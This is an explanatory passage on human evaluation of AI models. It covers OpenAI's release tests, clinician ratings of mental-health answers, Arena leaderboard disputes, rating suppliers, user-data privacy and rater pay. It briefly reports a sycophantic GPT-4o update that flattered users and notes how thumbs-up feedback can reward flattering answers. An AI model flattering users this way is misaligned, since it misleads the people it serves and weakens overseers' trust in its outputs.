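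In May 2025 OpenAI described the four parts of its review. One is offline evaluation, which runs a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. These tests are easy to repeat and show whether an update has damaged something the company already measures, but they can't reveal a problem nobody has written a test for. At the time, for example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.

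In expert testing, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk at length with the candidate model. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check". Because the testers can follow up on anything odd, they may notice a fault no one anticipated. But a handful of people can't measure how common the fault is, and it is hard to weigh one person's sense that something is off against a large set of good scores.

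Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could get the model to help with direct harm. They also test how the model responds in high-stakes situations, such as those involving suicide or health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards. A bad result could block a release. In May 2025, bad results on tests for deception or hallucination (inventing facts) generally could not block a release, and OpenAI used those tests more to track progress.

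OpenAI finishes with small A/B tests, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old version. Because these are real people with real requests, the tests can show whether they like the update in practice, but not whether the answers they like are good for them. A problem that affects one conversation in 100,000 will also probably not show up in a small trial.

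In April 2025, a sycophantic GPT-4o update passed this review even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI then promised that behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception or personality issues, could block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI added that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, especially for changes in tone or style.

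Some of this later checking needs no raters. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Software can catch a problem this quickly when it is already set up to flag it.

Tone is harder to monitor. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks, and that it had used user feedback to fix them. Two weeks later it updated the model again to remove teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May it made the successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, give fewer bullet-heavy answers. These faults weren't dangerous, but people had to notice that they were annoying.

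A safety improvement can make ordinary answers worse, so developers need to test both safety and the quality of ordinary answers. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time, the company compared everyday answers with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference.

Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, as OpenAI (2025) reported that August. This guards against a developer's blind spots, unless the other company shares them. There is still disagreement about what such tests can establish. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 release, argues that good scores on simulated everyday tasks don't justify broad claims about a model's alignment, meaning how well its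 aims match what people want.

### How many judgements an evaluation needs

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that expert evaluators had preferred o3-mini's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time. How much such a figure shows depends on how many comparisons lie behind it. If *p* is the win rate and *n* the number of comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Rearranged to give the number of comparisons, this becomes

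$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a win rate near 50% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,400. Halving the margin to one point quadruples *n* to about 9,600. A developer who only wants to know whether two equal models could produce a 56% win rate by chance needs fewer than 300 comparisons.

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the prompts represent what people ask. If forty raters with similar habits make 60 comparisons each, or if everyone judges answers to the same 100 prompts, 2,400 comparisons give the developer less information than the formula implies. Even so, 2,400 is under 0.2% of the number Meta gathered to train its chat models. A developer who wants a separate result for each of twenty languages or types of request needs 48,000 comparisons.

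Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose people read 1,000 randomly chosen chats and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*) to the power 1,000. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set that chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

If people read 1,000 chats and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in every million chats. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of chats read. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 chats without finding a failure.

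### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

OpenAI faced this problem when it tried to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in mental distress. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a one in ten chance of containing one, and collecting several hundred would mean reading several million messages.

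Software can narrow the search, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a million messages include 100 with real signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 messages, of which only one in a hundred is real. Human readers still have to sort through the flagged messages, but without the classifier they would have to read a hundred times as many. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly change its estimates. Its *Alignment Research Blog* has since described LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

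OpenAI therefore also tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. It wrote detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like in each area, had outside experts review its definitions and policies, retrained the model and measured it again. The company released the retrained GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It published the results on October 27, the same day as the Model Spec revision on delusions and emotional reliance.

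The experts came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers, rated answers for safety or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. The table gives their results, OpenAI's estimates from real traffic and its automatic test scores.

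| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Sample in the clinicians' comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Fall in undesired answers, by clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
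| Compliance on automatic tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

(The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

Experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people choosing yes or no by coin toss would agree half the time, so the ratings are informative, but experts still often disagreed.

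The clinicians' percentages are relative, so a 39% reduction could be a fall from 40% of answers to about 24%, or from 10% to about 6%. They aren't directly comparable with the figures below them in the table, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians' smaller improvements therefore don't show that they were stricter than the automatic grader. The remaining failures on the automatic tests also don't indicate how often ChatGPT fails in normal use, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for their difficulty.

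All three measures improved in all three areas, which is fairly good evidence that the answers got closer to what OpenAI wanted. The clinicians' ratings are the most valuable part of this evidence, because the automatic tests score the model against the same guides that OpenAI used to teach it and would miss a fault in those guides. A psychiatrist might notice one, though members of the same network had also helped to shape the project. OpenAI ran the study on its own product, and the study measured the quality of the answers but did not track what happened to people who received such answers.

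OpenAI doesn't have to repeat the whole exercise for every release. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It had also worked with the clinicians on reusable evaluations. Expert judgement is most needed when a problem is new or the guidance changes, and much of what the experts decide can then go into a cheaper test.

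### Public voting on Arena

Developers can also get human judgements without recruiting raters. On the website Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. The site has operated since 2023, and by January 2026 it had more than 5 million monthly users, according to LMArena (2026). Unlike a fixed benchmark, Arena can keep up with changes in how people use models, because they keep entering new prompts.

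The scores look more decisive than they are. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a mid-October ranking in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points and the tenth model had 1,494. On the standard Elo scale, a 31-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader about 54% of the time. Gemini's score, based on 4,892 votes, had a margin of error of 9 points either way. The sample-size formula gives a similar margin, since that many votes fix a win rate near 50% to within 1.4 percentage points, or about 10 points on the Elo scale. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were second and third with 1,507 and 1,504. Voters would need to compare those two directly about 50,000 times to establish a 3-point gap.

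LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) also lets a developer enter several unreleased versions of a model in Arena under anonymous labels. Each version receives at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it. Arena gives the developer the results privately and shares conversation data that can help improve the model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this arrangement had distorted the rankings. They examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they acknowledged this interest. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google 10 between January and March 2025. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, because luck probably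 contributed to it.

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice to show that luck alone could affect a model's score. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the advantage from private testing, but they report it inconsistently, as roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another.

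Arena disputed much of this in *Our response*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, including Cohere, for which it had tested nine unreleased models that year. It also said the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, said the simulation depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differed. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

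Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good entries would on average score a little over two standard errors, or about 13 points, too high. But the ranking is so crowded that 11 points would have moved the tenth model up to third in the October 2026 table.

New votes remove the luck, but a company still gains by choosing the version that Arena's voters really do like best. Arena sees this as the point of a good benchmark. It is a benefit only if the voters' preferences match what the model's eventual users need, and if those users get the version that won. Llama 4's users did not get that version. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the publicly available version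 to the rankings. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared three weeks later, the software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive to test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received 30% between them. When they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate closely with Arena's. The experiment shows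 that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much this training would raise a model's score from human voters.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score from old votes, but people no longer judge it on what they ask today.

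The researchers called for Arena to publish every result, limit the number of private variants, retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion, show models to voters more fairly and list every removal. Arena adopted some of these recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena (2026) says that once it starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it will publish the score. But according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw any of them, so Arena has not met the most important recommendation. Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks, because it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and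 other businesses. LMArena names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with.

Even a fair vote would cover only part of what a developer needs to know. Arena's voters choose their own prompts and follow no guidelines, so they don't test whether a model meets a revised Model Spec, and few are likely to recreate a mental health crisis. They may also reward answers that merely look good. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so competes with free ones, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The Iranian news agency Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* that Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy in 2026, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them.

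## How a rating operation is run

Unlike Arena's voters, paid raters usually work on prompts that the developer or its supplier has chosen, and judge the answers by written rules. OpenAI's Project Lily is unusually well documented because Cox saw leaked internal documents and real prompts. He reports more about the reviewers' work than about what OpenAI does with their ratings, so the evidence on the later steps comes mostly from other developers and from accounts of how companies buy this data.

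Suppose a nurse on ChatGPT's free plan asks whether she should put her savings into opening a bakery. She mentions that she hasn't told her husband and pastes in her business plan, which includes her name, phone number and opening date.

### Choosing the prompt

OpenAI can use the nurse's chat because of a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's help page on data controls, the setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. If she had used her hospital's Enterprise account, OpenAI would have left the chat out unless the hospital had agreed to share its data. The same rule applies to Business, education and healthcare workspaces and to software that connects to OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI also excludes chats that a user starts in temporary mode and doesn't save.

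These exclusions protect organisations' data but skew the sample. Ratings of consumer chats are a poor guide to how well ChatGPT serves a company's staff. A developer can fill some of the gap by paying specialists to write prompts. The Korean news site Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers were writing such prompts for OpenAI under the name Project Stagecraft, run by the supplier Handshake AI. Each freelancer adopts a "job persona" based on their own experience, in fields ranging from livestock farming to piloting aircraft, and writes a prompt as if asking a colleague to do real work. The prompt must include background, reference material and the expected deliverables.

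Prompts written by specialists don't expose users' private lives, but they are guesses at what people would ask, whereas a user actually typed the nurse's question. Lambert notes that writing prompts is now one of the main uses of human labour in this stage of training, because the prompts determine which topics the model learns from.

### Removing personal data

Before a reviewer sees the chat, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a small language model that labels the words in a text instead of writing new ones. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords, and replaces each with a placeholder. In the nurse's chat it should mask her name and phone number, and perhaps the opening date.

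OpenAI reports that the public version of the filter finds about 98% of the personal details in a standard benchmark. At that rate, if the filter misses each detail independently, about one in ten chats with five personal details would still contain at least one after filtering (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10). OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version, which may do better, but real chats are probably messier than the benchmark. The company warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, makes more mistakes in short texts, and is "not an anonymization tool".

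The filter also leaves in a lot of private information, because none of its categories covers health, family or money troubles. The reviewer will still learn that a nurse is hiding a bakery from her husband. OpenAI could hardly remove such details, because a reviewer can't judge advice about risking someone's savings without knowing about the savings. Masking even simple details can make a rating harder. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter hides the launch date in an email about a product launch, so a reviewer who saw only the masked email couldn't tell whether a reply had got the date right.

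Reviewers on Project Lily don't see usernames, but Cox reported that they see a "user memories summary", which describes the person's past use of ChatGPT and sometimes their location. In some of the conversations he saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. Meta's raters have described worse exposure. Fortune reported that contractors had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other clients. These claims came from four contractors who spoke to Business Insider, which is too few to establish how often this happened.

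### What companies tell users

Cox asked OpenAI whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts, and the company did not answer directly. After he published, it pointed him to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but on a page few people were likely to see. Elsewhere on its website, it discussed human review mainly in connection with safety and rule-breaking. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

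By December 2026, OpenAI's page on consumer data stated that authorised staff and outside service providers may read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also said there that it logs all such access, and asked people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but Cox reported that earlier ones remain eligible for review.

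Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review for people who have turned on a setting called "Help improve our AI models". Its training notice also lists chats that users submit as feedback and chats flagged for breaking the company's rules. New users see the setting when they sign up, but it is already on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. So on both services, new users share their chats unless they opt out.

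The two companies' practices still differ. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose by October 8, 2025 whether to allow training on their chats if they wanted to keep using Claude. If they allow it, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users who later change their minds can withdraw more than at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, although it can't remove them from models it has already trained.

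According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates each chat from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before review, and it gives access to only a small number of people involved in training. These are Anthropic's own assurances, whereas Cox was able to compare OpenAI's assurances with prompts that reviewers had received.

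European law may require more than a help page. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people about a transfer of their data before making it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. On this reading, OpenAI must still inform users even if it hides their usernames from contractors. But the case concerned the EU authority that handles failing banks, and it did not settle whether a notice like OpenAI's is enough.

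### Judging the answers

Next, the model writes several replies to the nurse. One might open with "What an inspiring dream!" and three emojis. Another might go straight to the bakery's cash flow, and a third might list general tips for new businesses. To get on-policy data, the developer needs to keep a suitable version of the model running while the raters work.

A Project Lily reviewer would first sum up the nurse's aim, perhaps as "wants to know whether this plan is realistic", then critique each reply and rate it from one to seven. Besides sycophancy and emojis, the guidelines discourage patronising language and "AI-speak". A reply that told the nurse "I know what that's like" would get a lower rating for claiming human experience.

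Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the replies may reduce sycophancy. Lambert raises the question, which he says John Schulman inspired, of whether the same person should do both. The nurse might well prefer the reply that praises her dream, but a separate reviewer has less reason to. The two roles are hard to separate when raters judge every turn of a live conversation, because the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose and someone has to be there to write the next message.

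### Rankings, scores and critiques

Suppose the model wrote four replies and the reviewer scored them 6, 5, 5 and 2. These scores also rank the replies, which gives six pairs. One pair is a tie, and a developer could train a reward model on the five that have a winner.

The scores contain information that the ranking does not. If another reviewer gave four poor replies 3, 2, 2 and 1, the ranking would be the same, and only the scores would show that the model had failed. Scores are therefore useful for tracking the quality of a released model, but people use the scale differently. If a strict rater scores the new version of a model and a lenient one scores the old version, the new version may look worse when it isn't. Rankings mostly avoid this problem when one person judges all the replies to a prompt, because that person's strictness affects every reply.

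According to Lambert, developers usually train on rankings and keep scores as extra information. A common format shows two answers side by side with a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to pick a side. When developers train the reward model, they often use only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly.

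A rater can explain the choice in a written critique, noting, for example, that the cheerful reply ignores the rent, which would use up the nurse's savings in five months. Researchers have also tried having raters mark individual words or rewrite the answer. Lambert thinks these methods provide more information but make collection more complicated.

| Format | Example | Most useful for | Main weakness |
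|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The cash-flow reply beats the cheerful one | Training a reward model | Doesn't show whether either reply was good |
| Score | 6 out of 7 | Tracking quality across versions | Raters use the scale differently |
| Critique | "Ignores the rent" | Finding out what to fix and clarifying the guidelines | Slow to write and hard to turn into a number |

Project Lily collects both scores and critiques. That takes longer than choosing between two answers, but it makes sense for a company that wants to change its model's manner and needs to know what people find grating.

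### Checking, delivery and retraining

A second person can re-judge some of the items before they go into training. This would have helped OpenAI in 2019, when careless raters' labels reached the reward model before anyone noticed. But careful people also disagree. Suppose a careful rater disagrees with the checker on 25% of comparisons, close to the rate among OpenAI's clinicians, while someone clicking at random disagrees on 50%. After 20 rechecked items, the careful rater will have about 5 disagreements and the random clicker about 10, but either could easily have 7 or 8. After 100 items, the expected counts are 25 and 50, and chance is very unlikely to hide the difference. Checking only a few items per rater is therefore a weak safeguard, especially when raters don't stay long.

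The supplier delivers the ratings in batches. The developer adds most of each batch to the reward model's training data before retraining and sets the rest aside as a test, as Meta did. The test prompts should not appear in the training data. If one pair of replies to the nurse is used for training and another for the test, the reward model may score well just by recognising replies from its training data.

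Lambert warns that all of this has to be ready before the first data arrives. If a developer can't start training on the data right away, it finds problems in the early batches too late to tell the supplier, and the data often becomes outdated.

### When the guidelines change

Project Lily's shifting guidelines are annoying for reviewers, and the changes can also undo the effect of their work.

Suppose OpenAI's first guidelines tell raters to reward warmth, and they choose a cheerful reply over an equally accurate plain one 80% of the time. OpenAI then decides that the cheerful reply is sycophantic and revises the guidelines, and raters now choose it 10% of the time. If OpenAI has 10,000 comparisons from before the change and 10,000 from after it, the cheerful reply won 8,000 of the first set and 1,000 of the second, or 45% of all 20,000.

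A reward model trained on everything will learn to predict 45%, because it has no way of knowing that the rules changed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx -0.2 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx -2.2$$

The first figure comes from the mixed data and the second from the new data alone. The old labels shrink the penalty for flattery to about a tenth of what the new guidelines imply. With the KL penalty's β at 0.5, the ideal policy would cut the odds of the cheerful reply, relative to the plain one, by a factor of 81 if trained on the new labels, but only 1.5 if trained on the mixed labels. Users would barely notice the change, even though raters had done the new work correctly.

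The revision can also make old comparisons invalid as a test. A reward model that always preferred the plain reply would be right on 90% of the new comparisons but only 20% of the old ones, so a developer who tested it on the old ones would think it had got much worse.

When the rating guidelines change, the developer can keep the old judgements that the change doesn't affect. If an earlier rater rejected a reply because it got the bakery's rent wrong, that judgement is still valid. If the developer has recorded which version of the guidelines each rater followed, it can find the comparisons that the change affects, then drop them or have people judge them again. A narrow change may therefore need only a few new ratings, but a vague instruction such as "sound more professional" could affect almost every pair.

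### Buying the ratings

Most developers buy ratings from suppliers that recruit and manage the raters. Lambert calls this purchasing one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and describes a sellers' market in which suppliers favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Suppliers often discount the first batches to win business. Some have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

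The buyer and supplier first agree on the instructions, which are long documents that set priorities and cover difficult cases. For fields in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the buyer also has to reserve raters weeks ahead. If its new model is late, the buyer can't always postpone the work and may have to pay for ratings of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration. The raters learn what the developer means by its guidelines, and the developer learns where they are unclear. The developer expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, though an inexperienced team may see no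 gain even then.

If the supplier charges $100 for an hour of a rater's time and each comparison takes ten minutes, a comparison costs about $17. The contract pays for 5,000 hours, which is about 20 people working full time, and produces 30,000 comparisons. If all six batches are the same size and the developer discards the first two, it keeps 20,000 comparisons, and the cost of each rises to $25. The developer wastes less if the early batches are small, as Meta's were.

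At the same prices, the 2,400 comparisons needed to measure a win rate to within two percentage points would cost $40,000. A developer that needs people only to measure its model can therefore spend far less than one that trains on their ratings. Lambert says many new teams avoid buying human comparisons and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. He also thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never contributes to a final model. This is partly because it is hard to know in advance which data will help, so a developer couldn't necessarily save that money by ordering less.

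### Dependence on suppliers

A supplier sees its customers' guidelines and often the answers of their unreleased models, so it can learn a good deal about what they are working on. This became a problem in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's models. Scale's customers included Meta's competitors Google and OpenAI.

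Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI confirmed days after the deal that it was ending its work with Scale. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google planned to leave too. The Meta deal was probably not OpenAI's only reason. A spokesperson said the company had already been winding down the work because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide, and Forbes had earlier reported the same. But just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had said the company intended to keep working with Scale.

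Leaving Scale was relatively easy for OpenAI because it got only a small fraction of its data from Scale. A smaller developer replacing its only supplier would have to agree on new instructions and repeat calibration, and might wait weeks for raters.

OpenAI moved some of its business to newer suppliers, including Mercor, a former recruitment company that finds experts to train and test AI models. Mercor has since become important enough to create similar risks. It handles payment for Project Lily's reviewers, some of whom come through another firm, Crossing Hurdles. According to Cox, Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach unrelated to Project Lily. Meta had evidently kept using other suppliers even though it owned almost half of Scale.

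Mercor kept growing after the breach. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported in November that the company had raised $750 million and doubled its valuation in about a year. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* adds that Mercor hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's co-founder, Foody (2026), presents working for both AI laboratories and other businesses as an advantage, saying, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," though a customer worried about its secrets might disagree.

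### From generalists to specialists

Scale began by using many contractors to do simple labelling of text and images, and later added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Developers wanted these experts because their models had improved. Most people can tell that a reply is full of emojis, but only someone with medical training can reliably spot a subtle mistake in a cardiology report.

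Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed data workers for six years. It describes cardiologists who design complex heart cases, check AI-written reports and rank a model's answers. On Prolific, a British platform for such work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Foody, who sells specialist knowledge, argues that demand for it grows as models improve, and his investors and customers are spending money as if he were right.

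Project Lily's reviewers don't seem to need a professional qualification. They judge tone and helpfulness, and flag only obvious factual mistakes. Specialists have joined generalist reviewers like these but haven't replaced them.

Pay varies enormously:

| Work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 |
| Doctors in the United States, on Scale's Outlier platform | up to $180 |
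| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Project Lily reviewer | more than $50 |
| Designer labelling videos for Meta | $21, later $16 |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, on Outlier | up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, on Outlier | up to $7.50 |

The figures for lawyers, physicists and engineers are advertised rates that PYMNTS took from Bloomberg. The Outlier and video-labelling figures come from Infobae, and the Project Lily figure comes from one contractor who spoke to Cox. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, also found platforms offering professionals $100 an hour or more. Most of these are the highest rates on offer rather than typical earnings, and they don't show how many hours of work are available. The top Outlier rate for American doctors is 24 times the top rate for Tagalog, but the tasks are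 different, so the gap isn't due to location alone.

### Working conditions and the quality of the ratings

Rating work can be insecure even when the hourly rate is high. Posada found that Outlier's terms let it delay or suspend payment during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason. He also cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms and heard from almost all of them about rising demands, less time for each task and falling pay. The designer in the table lost her $21-an-hour project, then saw the same work return days later under another name at $16.

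Shorter time limits probably make ratings worse. A rater with five minutes can see which reply to a nurse is friendlier, but may not have time to check a bakery's cash flow. Lambert notes that raters give too much weight to how an answer begins, and that the model can learn preferences for length and formatting. He doesn't attribute these biases to time pressure, but a hurried rater would presumably rely on such cues more. Falling pay also gives raters more reason to rush or to let a chatbot do the rating.

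Turnover among raters also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a developer's average score falls from 5.4 to 5.1 between two versions of its model, and half the raters left in the meantime. The new model may be worse, or the new raters may be stricter. The developer can find out by having the new raters score some of the old model's answers. If they score those answers 0.3 points lower than the old raters did, the model probably hasn't gotten worse. This check takes extra ratings, though fewer when a company keeps its raters.

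Suppliers sometimes choose to drop a whole workforce. In March 2024 Scale closed its Remotasks platform in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. According to Infobae, Scale cited stronger security protocols and said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted that Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors".

Workers have also gone to court. Scale and a subsidiary, along with the staffing company HireArt and several executives, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say that the workers were independent contractors. A judge had given the settlement provisional but not final approval by November 17, 2026. Lawyers' fees could take about $4.2 million of the money.

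A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly classifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. It alleges that Mercor sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens with monitoring software, and deducted hours before paying them. Foody says Mercor has created a new category of work. US law treats control over how people work as evidence that they are employees, so the more closely a supplier supervises its raters to keep their judgements careful and consistent, the harder it is to argue that they are independent contractors.

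## What users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down measure

Users rate answers for free. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and by that summer they were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. If they rated one message in a thousand, OpenAI would receive 2.5 million ratings a day, more than Meta collected in total for Llama 2. Whether these ratings could replace paid raters depends on whether a click measures the same thing as a rater's judgement.

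### What a click can tell a developer

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from real tasks, including uses that nobody at the company has thought of. A user who runs the code or follows the recipe in an answer may also find a fault that a rater couldn't see by reading it. OpenAI finds these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The volume of user ratings also helps reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 100,000, about 25 of a day's 2.5 million rated answers will have it. Raters would have to read 100,000 answers, on average, to find one case. This assumes that users notice the fault and are as likely to rate a faulty answer as any other. A click also doesn't identify the fault, so someone still has to read the answers that users disliked.

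| | Users | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Whoever feels like clicking | Whoever is assigned the item |
| What they are asked | Whether they liked the answer | Whether it meets written guidelines |
| What they can check | Whether it suits their purpose, and sometimes whether it works | What the text shows, and what they have time to look up |
| When they judge | Usually at once, sometimes after trying the answer | Usually at once |

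Voluntary clicks can favour the wrong answer even when most users have good judgement. Suppose 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, but 5% of delighted ones do. A frank answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 people and delights none, so it gets 8 thumbs-up. A flattering answer satisfies 400 and delights another 200, so it gets 14, despite pleasing fewer people. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He thinks people click thumbs-down out of frustration, and isn't surprised that thumbs-up clicks are linked to answers designed to keep people engaged.

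A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates a single answer, so the developer doesn't learn whether the user would have preferred a different one. The usual reward model needs pairs of answers. Lambert infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained a different kind, which predicts whether a user will click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

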